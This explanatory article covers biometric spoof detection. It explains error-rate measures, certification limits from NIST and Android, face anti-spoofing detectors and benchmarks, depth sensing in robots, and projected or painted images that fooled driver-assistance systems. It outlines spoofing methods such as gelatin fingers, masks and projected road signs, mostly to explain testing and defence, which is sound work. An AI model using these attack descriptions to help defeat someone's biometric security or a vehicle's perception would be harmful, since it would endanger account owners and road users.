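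BPCER depends on who counts as an ordinary user. A vendor might want to test its fingerprint reader only on perfectly clean fingers, but customers will arrive with dirty ones, and the people a detector misclassifies are often those whose presentations are only just acceptable. Measuring a low BPCER also takes a lot of people. ISO/IEC refers evaluators to the "rule of 30", a rule of thumb that an error rate should be based on at least 30 observed errors. For a BPCER of about 1%, that means around 3,000 honest presentations.

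### Rates for a whole system

APCER describes the detector alone. To unlock a phone, a fake must fool the detector and also match the owner's stored record. The impostor attack presentation accept rate, or IAPAR, is the share of impostor attacks of one species that the complete system accepts. If detection and matching failed independently of each other, one could simply multiply:

IAPAR = APCER × share of fakes that match

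With an APCER of 20% and a matcher that accepts half of the fakes, IAPAR would be 10% if the two checks were independent. In real systems they are unlikely to be. A poor print may be both easier to detect and less likely to match, while a good one passes both checks. In that case, the true IAPAR is higher than the product of the two rates.

A low IAPAR can come from a good detector or a bad fake. Android therefore requires testers to show that an instrument would pass verification if spoof detection were absent or switched off. If it wouldn't, all tests with that species are invalid.

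A low IAPAR can also come from a matcher so strict that it rejects almost everyone. In one of ISO/IEC's illustrations, a matching threshold brings IAPAR down to 0%, but the system then rejects its rightful users 65% of the time. A more lenient threshold reduces the false rejections to 1% and raises IAPAR to 41%. For this reason the 2023 edition of the standard added the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate, or RIAPAR. At a matching threshold τ,

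RIAPAR(τ) = IAPAR(τ) + FRR(τ)

The two settings have RIAPARs of 65% and 42%. In another example, where the scores separate better, a well-chosen threshold gives an IAPAR of 3% and an FRR of 4%, so the RIAPAR is 7%.

RIAPAR counts the strict matcher's false rejections against it, but it is a crude measure. The IAPAR is a share of attacks and the FRR is a share of honest attempts, so their sum is not a share of anything. It also weights break-ins and lockouts equally. A RIAPAR of 7% could describe a system that admits 7% of attacks and never rejects its owner, or one that admits no attacks and rejects its owner 7% of the time. A bank would probably prefer the second, and someone unlocking a music player might prefer the first. It is a little odd that ISO/IEC requires this sum when it doesn't let evaluators merge APCER and BPCER, but a reader who also has the IAPAR and FRR loses no information.

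### Attack potential and laboratory "levels"

Bjorn objected that the gelatin attack took skill and a laboratory, but none of these rates measures how much skill or equipment an attack requires. Security evaluators rate this separately as attack potential, a measure of the capability to attack a product given the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation.

The rating comes from the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. For biometrics, a European research project called BEAT proposed a points scheme. Evaluators award points for the time and expertise an attack takes, knowledge of the product, access to the product, access to the victim's biometric trait, and the attack's success rate. The total places the attack on a six-level scale: minimal, basic, enhanced-basic, moderate, high and beyond high.

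The scheme scores the effort of working out an attack separately from the effort of carrying it out. These could be very different for gelatin fingers, because Matsumoto and colleagues had to find out what worked, while anyone who read the published method could start from there. An attack that begins as difficult research can therefore become fairly easy without any change in the product.

Attack potential also limits which species count towards the worst case. If AP is the chosen level, the overall rate becomes

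APCER(AP) = the highest APCER among species that need attack potential AP or less

A lock for a garden shed might reasonably have a low APCER for basic-level attacks and a high APCER for high-level ones. If APCER were not restricted to attacks at a given level, a single very expensive mask could determine every product's score.

A Common Criteria evaluation uses these ratings more strictly than a performance test does. The evaluator first checks that the detector meets its required error rates on a standard set of attacks, then tries to defeat it by any means within the chosen attack potential. If one "golden fake" succeeds repeatably, the product fails, however low its earlier error rates were. ISO/IEC describes a similar way to find effective fakes in PAD tests, in which testers try many instruments briefly and then concentrate on those that got through at least once. Under the strictest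 version, an instrument that gets through a second time counts as successful.

The ISO/IEC standard has no "Level 1" or "Level 2" grades, although vendors often say that a product has passed testing at one of these levels under the standard. It specifies how to test and what to report, but it sets no pass mark and leaves evaluators to choose the species and attack types. Its "levels of evaluation" refer to how much of the system the evaluator tests: the detector alone, the detector with the capture device, or everything including the matcher.

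The numbered levels come from laboratories and certification schemes. For example, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for passwordless login, applies the BEAT factors across three levels when it tests mobile devices. Such grades give some idea of how much effort the tested attacks took. But Level 2 at one laboratory may not involve the same artefacts as Level 2 at another, so a buyer needs to know whose scale it is, which species the testers used and how many times they tried each one.

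### What the rates mean in use

Suppose a laboratory presents one species 150 times and the detector catches it every time. The measured APCER is 0%, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 150 failures in a row is (1 − p)^150. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.020

So the test shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 2%. When none of n attempts succeeds, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

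If the laboratory had instead divided the 150 attempts equally among six species, it would have made only 25 with each, and the limit for any one species would be about 11%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts per species with no successes. These figures are optimistic if the tester reused the same few fakes, because repeated attempts with one mask are not independent evidence about masks in general.

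Low rates also add up over repeated tries. Suppose a detector misses 2% of attacks, every missed attack gets in, and an attacker may try 50 times. The chance that at least one try succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.64

or 64%. Independence matters a great deal here too. The 2% might be an average over masks of which one in 50 always works and the rest never do. An attacker with a single mask would then have a 2% chance however often they tried. On the other hand, an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 64%. A learning agent resembles that attacker, and it may get far more than 50 attempts. At 500 independent tries and the same 2% miss rate, the chance of never succeeding is about one in 24,000.

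Operators meet a different problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one presentation in 1,000 is an attack, APCER is 2% and BPCER is 1%. Out of 100,000 presentations, 100 are attacks and the detector flags 98 of them. The other 99,900 are honest, and it flags 999 of those. The share of alarms that are real attacks is

98 / (98 + 999) ≈ 0.09

so about 91% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A better APCER would barely help. Even if the detector caught every attack, the share would still be about 9%. Cutting BPCER to 0.1% would raise it to about half.

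Only two of the nearly 99,000 presentations the same detector accepts are attacks, so an operator can trust a pass much more than an alarm, and might respond to an alarm with a second check rather than an accusation. These figures depend on how common attacks are. If one presentation in ten were an attack, about 92% of alarms would be correct. The proportion of attacks may well change once people learn that a particular fake works.

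### The limits that NIST and Android set

Since ISO/IEC sets no pass mark, other organisations have had to choose one. NIST's guidelines on online identity for US federal agencies use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

NIST requires PAD with an IAPAR below 7% when an organisation uses biometric comparison to check a new applicant's identity remotely, and the tests must conform to the ISO/IEC standard. If the applicant appears in person, an operator must instead look at the face or fingers for unnatural materials.

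When existing users log in, NIST requires PAD for face recognition, recommends it for irises and fingerprints, and bans voice comparison. The 7% limit is a recommendation at login. An earlier draft recommended a limit of 15%, according to comments from FaceTec, a company that sells face verification software. FaceTec urged NIST to require 0% instead. No finite number of tests could prove that the true rate is zero, but a laboratory could require zero successful attacks in a stated number of attempts.

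NIST also limits consecutive failed attempts. A system with PAD that meets NIST's requirements may allow ten failures in a row, after which it must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 100 consecutive failures, it must disable biometric login. Without PAD, the limits are five and 50.

At an IAPAR of 7%, an attacker with ten independent tries has a 52% chance of getting in, and one with 100 tries has a chance above 99.9%. The delays would add only about 45 minutes. If a fake always works against 7% of users and never against the others, the chance stays at 7% however many times the attacker tries. The real figure presumably lies between these. The guidelines allow a face or fingerprint only in combination with a physical authenticator, so the attacker would also need to steal a device.

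Android sorts phones' biometric systems into three classes. Android's spoof acceptance rate is the share of attacks that unlock the phone, so it is closer to IAPAR than to APCER. Android also assigns species to levels A and B, with looser limits for B, presumably because those attacks take more effort. In the table, the limits for a single species are the same in every class, but the stronger recommendation in the last column differs between classes.

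| Android class | All species together | Level A species | Level B species | Any single species | Recommended for any single species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 (formerly Strong) | 0–7% | at most 7% | at most 20% | at most 40% | at most 7% |
| Class 2 (formerly Weak) | 7–20% | at most 20% | at most 30% | at most 40% | at most 20% |
| Class 1 (formerly Convenience) | 20–30% | at most 30% | at most 40% | at most 40% | at most 30% |

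The overall figures only make sense as averages over species, because a single species may succeed 40% of the time in any class. Suppose a tester tries ten species equally often on a phone, and one succeeds 40% of the time while the other nine succeed 3% of the time. The average is 6.7%, so the phone could qualify for Class 3 if it also met the limits for levels A and B. Under ISO/IEC's worst-case approach, the phone's headline figure would be 40%, which is more relevant to an attacker who knows which species to use.

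The 40% cap excludes the most lopsided systems. ISO/IEC's System 1, which misses every attack from one species, would fail in every class if those attacks unlocked the phone. System 2, which misses 15% of the attacks from each species, could reach Class 2.

The classes have different privileges. A Class 3 system can be used for up to 72 hours before the phone requires a PIN, pattern or password, and it can approve actions inside apps, such as payments. The other two classes can be used for at most 24 hours, and the phone also requires one of these after three incorrect attempts or four idle hours. If a Class 2 phone accepts 20% of spoofs, at least one of three independent tries would succeed 49% of the time.

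Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that 7% is too high for a class described as strong, and that the acceptable rate should be closer to 1%. The lower limit would take much more testing to verify. Android recommends enough testing for a margin of error of five percentage points, which it estimates at 385 attempts for each of ten subjects, or about 32 hours of work. By Android's estimate, a phone that measures 7% in such a test could have a true rate from 2% to 12%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 800 hours. These estimates are cautious, because Android's number of attempts is what a tester would need if the true rate were near 50%, where random variation is greatest.

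## Detecting a depiction from the captured signal alone

Passive detection uses only the captured signal. The user looks at the camera, and the system decides from the picture or video whether a live face was in front of it. This requires no special hardware and no further action from the user, but it works only while depictions are imperfect, since a perfect one would give the detector the same input as a live face.

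### From capture to verdict

Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, describe a fairly typical passive detector. A program finds the face in a video frame, widens the box around it by 30% and resizes the contents to 224 by 224 pixels. A network turns these pixels into 512 numbers, the features. A last layer combines the features into a score, which for two classes amounts to

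z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of features, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and p is the estimated probability that the face is live. The system accepts the face if p reaches a threshold.

Later steps cannot recover detail lost at an earlier one. If the 224 pixels span 20 centimetres of face and background, each pixel covers about 0.9 millimetres, so the network never receives the finest grain of paper or ink.

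### Physical differences between a face and a picture of one

Surface texture is one of the oldest cues. Printed paper has fibres and dots instead of the pores and fine hair of skin. A screen is a grid of coloured dots and a camera sensor is also a grid, so a photo of a screen can show broad bands called moiré. If a screen shows 230 lines across the width of a picture and the camera samples it with 224 columns, the bands repeat 230 − 224 = 6 times, which is coarse enough to show up in a small image. These patterns disappear when the camera is out of focus or cannot resolve them, or when compression smooths them out. A silicone mask doesn't produce them at all, because it has no screen grid or paper grain.

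Reflection depends on material and shape. Skin scatters the light that enters it, which softens the reflection, and a curved face has highlights on the nose and forehead. Paper and glass are flat and tend to reflect light evenly or as a single broad glare. The shading in a photograph is also fixed, so it may not match the lighting in the room where someone holds it up. Soft, even light hides most of these differences. A mask is curved and has real shading, so only the difference in material remains to distinguish it from a face.

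Motion can reveal that a surface is flat. When a camera moves sideways, near things shift across the image more than far ones, in proportion to 1/distance. If a nose is 40 centimetres away and the ears are 50, the ears shift 80% as far as the nose. All parts of a flat print held square to the camera shift equally. A real face also blinks and changes expression. A still image contains none of this evidence. A video replay reproduces the blinking, and a mask on a living head has both depth and movement.

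Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, because blood absorbs light. Remote photoplethysmography recovers a pulse from these changes in ordinary video. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the pulse as absent from prints and replays. That is certainly true of prints, but a recording of a live face could in principle preserve the colour changes, although compression often destroys them. The method also takes time, since a selfie video of one or two seconds contains only one or two beats at 60 beats a minute.

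The area around the face may show the edge of a sheet, the frame of a tablet or the fingers holding it. This evidence is lost if the depiction fills the captured image or if the system crops tightly around the face. NIST has tested the effect of cropping.

Most of these cues are flaws in a particular medium, so an attack in a new medium may not have them. Pulse and natural movement are signs of life, so they depend less on the medium, but they can't expose a living person who uses make-up to look like someone else.

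### Hand-made features and trained networks

Early developers designed the features by hand. The best-known texture feature, the local binary pattern, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and records a 1 for each neighbour at least as bright and a 0 for each darker one. The eight digits form one of 256 codes, and counting how often each code occurs across the face summarises its texture. The Fourier transform breaks an image into stripes of different widths, so a screen's regular pattern appears as a spike at one width.

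An engineer who picks features this way knows what the detector responds to, but has to anticipate every useful cue. In *From Intuition to Investigation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) revive such features as tools that a vision-language model can call while it examines a face. In their examples, the model tended to use frequency tools for prints and replays and edge-finding tools for masks, while texture tools helped with all three. Its average error on unfamiliar datasets was 10.63% when it could only zoom in and 7.54% with all the tools.

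Trained networks find their own features. Developers supply labelled images of live faces and attacks, and training reduces the same loss, −log p(y | x), as in an ordinary image classifier. The network can lower this loss by using any difference between the two groups of images. If a laboratory filmed its live faces by a window and its attacks under a ceiling lamp, the colour of the light would separate the classes perfectly and the network could ignore the faces. Yusuf and colleagues warn that a cue that works within one dataset can reflect how people collected the data as much as the attack. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) uses unfamiliar data for validation, on the grounds that shortcuts become visible there.

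A network that avoids such shortcuts still learns only the attacks in its training data. Training on prints and replays teaches it to separate paper and screens from live faces, but doesn't determine how it will classify a silicone mask. It may well classify the mask as a live face, because the mask is curved and produces no moiré.

Foundation models, which have already learned general visual features from very large image collections, give developers a better starting point. One option is to freeze the model and train only the last layer. Another is low-rank adaptation, which leaves a large matrix of weights W unchanged and adds a small correction:

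W′ = W + BA

In Yusuf and colleagues' detector, W has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, while B (768 × 8) and A (8 × 768) have 12,288 in total. The researchers adapted 24 of CLIP's matrices this way, so the detector has only 295,938 newly trained numbers, including those in its last layer. It therefore has less capacity to memorise the quirks of a small dataset, though it could still do so.

### Modelling only live faces

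A one-class detector learns only from bona fide presentations. It models what live faces look like and rejects anything that differs too much. Because it needs no examples of attacks, it should in principle detect a new kind of mask as easily as an old one.

Unusual images are often genuine. A live face in poor light, or filmed with a new camera, may lie further from the model than a good mask filmed under familiar conditions. Loosening the threshold to accept the live face also lets in the mask, while tightening it raises BPCER. The detector also has no examples showing which deviations matter.

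Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *DINOFAS*, take a middle course. Their detector learns one reference point c for live faces and scores an image by its distance from that point:

d(x) = ‖ z/‖z‖ − c/‖c‖ ‖

where z is the image's list of features. Dividing by the lengths leaves only directions, so d runs from 0, when the two directions agree, to 2, when they are opposite. Training pulls live faces towards a distance of 0.5 or less, an angle of about 29 degrees, and pushes attacks out to 1.6 or more, about 106 degrees.

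DINOFAS needs examples of attacks during training so that it can push their features away from those of live faces, so it is not a pure one-class detector. This training is meant to gather live faces into a compact group, with new attacks falling outside it. A second branch of the network learns to classify attacks by type, but its training signal cannot alter the features that the two branches share.

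### Leaving one dataset out

Researchers usually test how well face spoof detectors generalise using four public datasets: MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU. In the leave-one-dataset-out protocol, they train a detector on three datasets and test it on the fourth, repeat this with each dataset held out in turn, and average the four results. The cameras, rooms and people differ between training and testing, but the attacks are mostly prints and video replays in both.

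The usual score is the half total error rate, the average of the share of attacks accepted and the share of live faces rejected. Random guessing scores 50%. ISO/IEC rules out this kind of average, which doesn't show which of the two errors a detector makes. Percentages in the rest of this section are averages of this kind unless otherwise noted.

A different protocol leaves one type of attack out of training and then tests the detector on it. *DINO-VPT* (2026) reports a coarse version, in which a detector is trained on digitally altered faces and tested on physical attacks, and then the reverse. SiW-Mv2, a dataset with 14 types of attack, allows a finer version that leaves out each type in turn.

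### How much accuracy falls on unfamiliar data

Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, measured the fall most directly. They froze 24 pretrained image models and trained only a last layer on each, using one of the four datasets at a time. They then tested each detector on separate images from the same dataset and on the other three datasets. For comparison, they also tested two detectors built for PAD, including DeepPixBiS.

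| Detector | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B, frozen | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, frozen | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| DeepPixBiS, fully trained | 3.4% | 43.1% |

InternViT-6B had the lowest error on familiar data but was slightly worse than a far smaller version of CLIP on unfamiliar data. DeepPixBiS did even worse on unfamiliar data. After training on Replay-Attack, it made no errors on that dataset's test images, but its error on the other three datasets was 47% to 61%, about as bad as guessing. A detector's score on its own dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its score on others.

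Lorenz and colleagues call their scores a lower bound on what the models can do, because they trained only a small part of each detector. They seem to be right. Yusuf and colleagues adapted CLIP's internal weights instead of freezing them, and reported an average error of 11.36% on the same twelve pairings of training and test dataset. More varied training data also helped. The error was 3.74% with three training datasets and 2.35% when they added a fourth, CelebA-Spoof.

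*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026), the second foundation-model benchmark, tested 15 pretrained models using the leave-one-dataset-out protocol. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.96. The researchers trained the best one, a version of DINOv2, further with simulated print and screen flaws, and its error was 7.63%. When they trained on only two datasets, the errors on the other two were 8.29% and 12.11%, compared with over 30% for several older methods.

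DINOFAS had an overall error of 9.09% under the leave-one-dataset-out protocol, ranging from 3.75% on MSU-MFSD to 17.25% on Replay-Attack. On SiW-Mv2, its error averaged 4.31% when one attack type was left out of training each time, ranging from 0% for paper masks to 19.62% for novelty glasses.

These results don't show that modelling live faces is the better approach. Yusuf's group, which shares several members with the DINOFAS team, got 3.74% and 3.36% on the same two tests with an ordinary two-class detector. Knowledge of the attacks also seems to have helped DINOFAS. With the distance objective alone, its leave-one-dataset-out error was 14.16%. The full gain came only after Ibrahim and colleagues added the attack-naming branch and a penalty that kept the two branches' features apart.

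### Nylon masks as a new attack

Manasa and colleagues tested five published detectors on an attack that none of them had trained on, a stretchable nylon mask printed with a face. They photographed 100 live people and 28 masks with one model of phone. Volunteers and mannequins wore the masks, sometimes on the back of the head. The researchers ran four versions of each detector, trained on different combinations of public datasets, and did not retrain any of them.

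The table gives the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are the same, averaged over the four versions.

| Detector | Person, front | Person, back of head | Mannequin, front | Mannequin, back of head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.95% | 6.28% | 6.66% | 6.23% |
| DGUA | 3.39% | 4.43% | 4.15% | 3.39% |
| FLIP | 9.07% | 5.89% | 15.67% | 14.87% |
| LMFD | 12.57% | 9.19% | 12.51% | 11.12% |
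| GACD | 17.41% | 28.40% | 20.00% | 20.18% |

A new type of attack is not always hard to detect. Manasa and colleagues suggest that a mask on the front of the face is often easy to detect because the fabric blurs and stretches the picture in a consistent way.

Leave-one-dataset-out scores would have been a poor guide to this ranking. In published comparisons under that protocol, GACD had an error of 6.52% and CF had 11.57%, but CF did far better on the nylon masks. Part of the reason is that GACD's results varied so much with its training datasets that their standard deviation exceeded their average in every column. The 51,218 attack images also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from short videos of the same 28 masks and are far from independent.

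### Steady progress or a few familiar datasets

The published leave-one-dataset-out scores look like rapid progress. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, the error falls from 15.67% for a method published in 2021 to 1.33% for I-FAS, a system built on a vision-language model. Newer detectors also do better outside the usual four datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on CelebA-Spoof alone and tested it on eleven other datasets, some with kinds of mask absent from training. Its error was 7.54%, compared with 11.30% for I-FAS and more than 20% for two older designs.

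A sceptic can reply that researchers have for years been choosing methods by their scores on the same four datasets, the newest of which dates from 2017. Feng and colleagues, for example, picked their version of DINOv2 because it did best in the leave-one-dataset-out tests, then reported its improved score on those same tests. They also used the test data to set the threshold at the point where the two error rates were equal, which an operator can't do because it requires knowing which faces are attacks.

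Detectors with excellent scores under the usual protocol have done much worse in other tests.

| Detector | Leave-one-dataset-out | Other test | Error in the other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FAS | 1.33% | One training dataset, eleven test datasets | 11.30% |
| FLIP | 3.01% | One training dataset, eleven test datasets | 18.73% |
| FoundPAD | about 10% | One training dataset, many new attack types | about 49% |

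The comparison is a little unfair, since the other tests also change the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' test, I-FAS averaged about 7.7% even on the four usual datasets, so harder test images explain only part of its decline. But a detector in use will also operate under conditions that its developers did not choose.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the FoundPAD result in *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing*. They trained detectors on one of the four usual datasets, which contains prints and replays, and tested them on two datasets that also contain masks, mannequins, make-up and partial coverings. Their detector did best, with average errors of 22.26% and 22.46%. Hand-made texture features had errors of nearly 50%.

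Both readings are partly right. Detectors have become much better at recognising prints and replays in new rooms and through new cameras, and gains on eleven datasets are unlikely to be just overfitting to four. Results on new types of attack are much less consistent. In the most favourable of Jiang and colleagues' tests, most attack types had error rates below 3%, and the errors were concentrated in make-up and partial coverings. Those attacks leave much of the real face visible, so a detector that relies on flaws in paper, screens or masks has little to detect.

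A threshold may not carry over to a new setting, even when the type of attack stays the same. For *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026) used smart glasses to film live people and silicone masks, either seated in cars or walking towards the wearer. They set each threshold on validation data so that about 1% of attacks would pass. A detector trained and tested on the car footage accepted 0.23% of attacks and rejected no live faces.

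| Trained on | Tested on | Attacks accepted | Live faces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Cars | 0.23% | 0.00% |
| Cars | Walking | 20.52% | 1.99% |
| Walking | Cars | 0.04% | 38.37% |
| Walking | Walking | 5.16% | 24.71% |

The change of scene made one detector too lenient and the other too strict. A detector trained on walking subjects also had difficulty with them, so unfamiliarity is not the only cause of the errors. The sizes of these errors are very uncertain, because the researchers had only four masks and repeated each experiment three times. The 95% confidence interval for the 38.37% figure runs from 0% to almost 100%. An operator who moved such a detector to a new setting would need to collect labelled attacks there to know whether its threshold had become too lenient or too strict.

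## Checking with depth and other sensors

A printed face can match a live one's colours at every pixel, but it doesn't have the same shape. A depth sensor's measurements therefore differ between the two, even when the print has no visible flaw for a passive detector to find.

### How distance gives a picture away

Two cameras side by side can measure distance because, as with a single moving camera, near points shift more than far ones. The shift of a point between the two images, known as the disparity, is

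d = B × F / Z

where B is the distance between the cameras, F is their focal length in pixels and Z is the distance to the point. With cameras 6 centimetres apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a nose 40 centimetres away has a disparity of 105 pixels and ears 50 centimetres away have 84, a difference that a print held square to the cameras lacks. Tilting the print doesn't hide its flatness, because, as Yao and colleagues point out, a plane in space is still a plane when disparity replaces distance. Software can fit a plane to the measurements, and a real nose will stick out of it by many pixels.

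Lidar sends out laser light and times its return. If the round trip takes time t and c is the speed of light, the distance is

Z = c × t / 2

so the 10 centimetres between nose and ears correspond to about two-thirds of a nanosecond. Lidar supplies its own light and works in the dark. Radar and ultrasonic sensors do much the same with radio waves and sound, usually in far less detail.

An infrared camera gives evidence about material instead of shape. A tablet screen emits visible light but very little infrared, so a replayed face that looks perfect in colour may be almost black in infrared. Neither depth nor infrared is certain to catch a mask, which is not flat and may reflect infrared much as skin does. (Some camera makers also use depth to check that a signed photo shows a real scene and not a screen.)

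Extra sensors also create practical problems. *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions* (2025) notes that colour, infrared and depth images come from different cameras under varied conditions, so the gap between training data and real use tends to be wider than with colour alone. When a sensor is missing, the method in that paper estimates infrared and depth features from the colour image, and *FMA-Net* (2026) generates the missing images. The *FMA-Net* tests withhold infrared, depth or both in 70% or 100% of cases.

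Depth generated from a colour image may help a network make better use of that image, but it adds no new measurement. A system that has lost both extra sensors is therefore a passive colour detector again, even if its network fills in the missing data.

### A robot that reached for a photograph

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PointVLA*, tested what depth data adds to robot control. Their robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Developers usually train these models on colour images alone. Li and colleagues also gave one such model, DexVLA, a point cloud, which is a set of measured positions on the surfaces in view. To preserve what DexVLA had already learned, they left most of it unchanged and fed the point cloud into five of the 32 blocks that generate movements, choosing blocks the model could skip without failing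 at its task.

The robot had two arms beside a conveyor belt, with colour cameras on its wrists and a lidar depth camera, the RealSense L515, overhead. Its usual job was to pack laundry detergent into a box. For the test, the researchers replaced the detergent with a photo of it on a screen lying on the belt. The photo looked different from the side but closely resembled the real detergent from above. OpenVLA and DexVLA, which received only colour images, both tried to pick it up, and DexVLA kept trying. PointVLA, the version that also received a point cloud, did not reach for it.

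DexVLA is the better comparison, because PointVLA is essentially DexVLA with depth added. But the demonstration was small, with one product on one screen, and Li and colleagues do not say how many trials they ran.

A robot that seldom reached for anything would also pass this test, but inactivity alone probably does not explain why PointVLA did not reach for the image on the screen. In 11 runs of the ordinary packing job with real detergent, PointVLA completed at least one of the five steps nine times and all five twice. DexVLA also completed at least one step nine times, but never all five.

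Another of their tests suggests that the colour-only models had partly memorised where to reach. During training, a piece of bread lay on foam 3 millimetres thick. When the researchers raised the foam to 52 millimetres, the colour-only models pushed down towards the old height and failed, while PointVLA adjusted and picked up the bread.

A model given depth input may not use it. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) separates two measurements for robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements. Benefit compares a policy that has depth with one that has only colour. Reliance compares a policy's results when its depth input is intact with its results when that input is blanked or taken from another scene. A policy with low reliance could do well in ordinary tests and still reach for a photograph of an object, even with a depth camera.

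A depth check can mistake a real object for a depiction if the camera fails to detect its surface. PointVLA left the screen alone because the point cloud was empty where the detergent should have been. That inference is reasonable for a bottle of detergent, but it may not be for glass. *Morphometric Imitation* (2026) used the same model of depth camera while a robot hand picked up household objects. The camera returned no depth readings for the glass of a wineglass, only for some ping-pong balls inside it. It also missed parts of dark objects, such as a black alarm clock.

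*StereoPolicy* (2026) describes glass cups that partly or completely vanished from depth videos as a robot lifted them. Its own method avoids this problem by using the images from two cameras without first reconstructing depth, but the robot still hung up a glass cup in only 3 of 20 trials. A robot that treats every gap in its depth data as empty space might correctly ignore a photograph but knock over a wineglass, so it has to distinguish a flat surface from a missing reading.

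### Pictures that made cars brake

Researchers had found a similar weakness in cars several years earlier. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) projected images, which they called phantoms, near a Tesla Model X and a car with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit that warns the driver. Different phantoms caused the systems to brake, steer into the oncoming lane or issue notices about road signs that did not exist.

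Later that year, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) extended the tests in *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system) to a newer version of Tesla's hardware and to phantoms shown briefly within advertisements on a screen. The Tesla stopped in the middle of a road for a displayed stop sign and braked from 18 to 14 miles per hour for a projected pedestrian. The Mobileye unit, which doesn't drive the car, issued false notifications. These results are for 2020 systems, and both companies have had years to change them.

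The Model X braked for a projected pedestrian even though it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, and a projection has no depth for them to detect. The researchers believed that a "better safe than sorry" policy made the car treat the flat image as real, according to a statement from Ben-Gurion University (2020), where they worked. They were inferring Tesla's design from outside the company. Tesla told them that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, is only for attentive drivers who are ready to take over, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*.

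A policy of that kind would be quite rational. Let p be the probability that the pedestrian is real, H the harm of hitting a person and C the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (C + H). If H is 1,000 times C, the car should brake whenever p is above about 0.1%. Evidence from radar can only change the decision if it pushes p below that, and a radar that sometimes misses real pedestrians won't. Ben Nassi, who led the research, warned that a car which ignored everything its other sensors had not confirmed would probably have some accidents.

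Charlie Miller, then head of autonomous vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, objected that the attack would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars, because lidar measures distance and velocity and is unaffected by what a billboard displays. The researchers had not tested such a car. Miller's argument seems right for the pedestrian, since lidar would measure ordinary road where the person appeared to stand. It is less convincing for the stop sign, because a real stop sign is also flat and its message is painted on. Lidar might show that the sign was part of a larger panel, but the car would still need a camera to read it and some knowledge of where road signs belong.

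Nassi and colleagues proposed GhostBusters, a defence that needs only the camera. When an ordinary detector finds a road sign, four small neural networks each examine a different aspect of it.

| Network | What it receives | What can reveal a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Brightness across the sign | A projection gives off more light than a real sign |
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign removed | No road sign would stand there |
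| Surface | The sign alone, in colour | Bricks or leaves show through |
| Depth | Motion between video frames | The sign and its background shift together |

Another model combines their outputs into one decision, in what the researchers call a committee of experts. With its threshold set so that it rejected no real signs in the test, the committee missed 0.6% of phantoms. A single network trained for the same job missed 2.4%.

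The committee members all depend on one camera, though, and a depiction that reproduced all four aspects would pass. The depth network is little help with a projected road sign, for the same reason that lidar is little help. The test images came from the same two collections as the training images, one of real signs and one of projections on nine surfaces, both filmed on drives. Face detectors often do much worse on unfamiliar data, and this detector might too.

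The finding that no real signs were rejected is also limited evidence, because the test had only 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs, the result would be compatible with a true rejection rate of about 0.06%, or six signs in 10,000. Cars pass so many signs that this rate would matter, and ignoring a real stop sign is worse than obeying a false one.

Systems also make such mistakes when nobody has planted anything. *bAdvertisement* (2022), a follow-up that used printed advertisements, includes pictures of a Tesla display showing a Burger King sign as a stop sign and the moon as a yellow traffic light. Its experiments showed that the Mobileye 630 PRO did not use an object's colour or context. Checking context alone might well have prevented the error with the moon.

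### The painted wall

In March 2025 the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober tested cars against a wall painted to look like the road and sky behind it. Unlike a phantom, which makes a clear road look blocked, the wall made a blocked road look clear. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) reports that a Tesla crashed through the wall, while a Lexus with Luminar's lidar stopped in front of it. Tesla relied on cameras by then. It had removed radar in 2021, according to *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026).

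George's update lists problems The Verge had raised with the video: Autopilot seemed to be off during parts of the test, Rober used several takes, and Luminar itself promoted the video. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* addresses the complaint about Autopilot. The footage shows that it was on as the car approached at about 40 miles per hour and disengaged a fraction of a second before impact. NDTV reported that Rober posted raw footage and said he didn't know why Autopilot had disengaged 17 frames before the wall, since his feet were not on the pedals.

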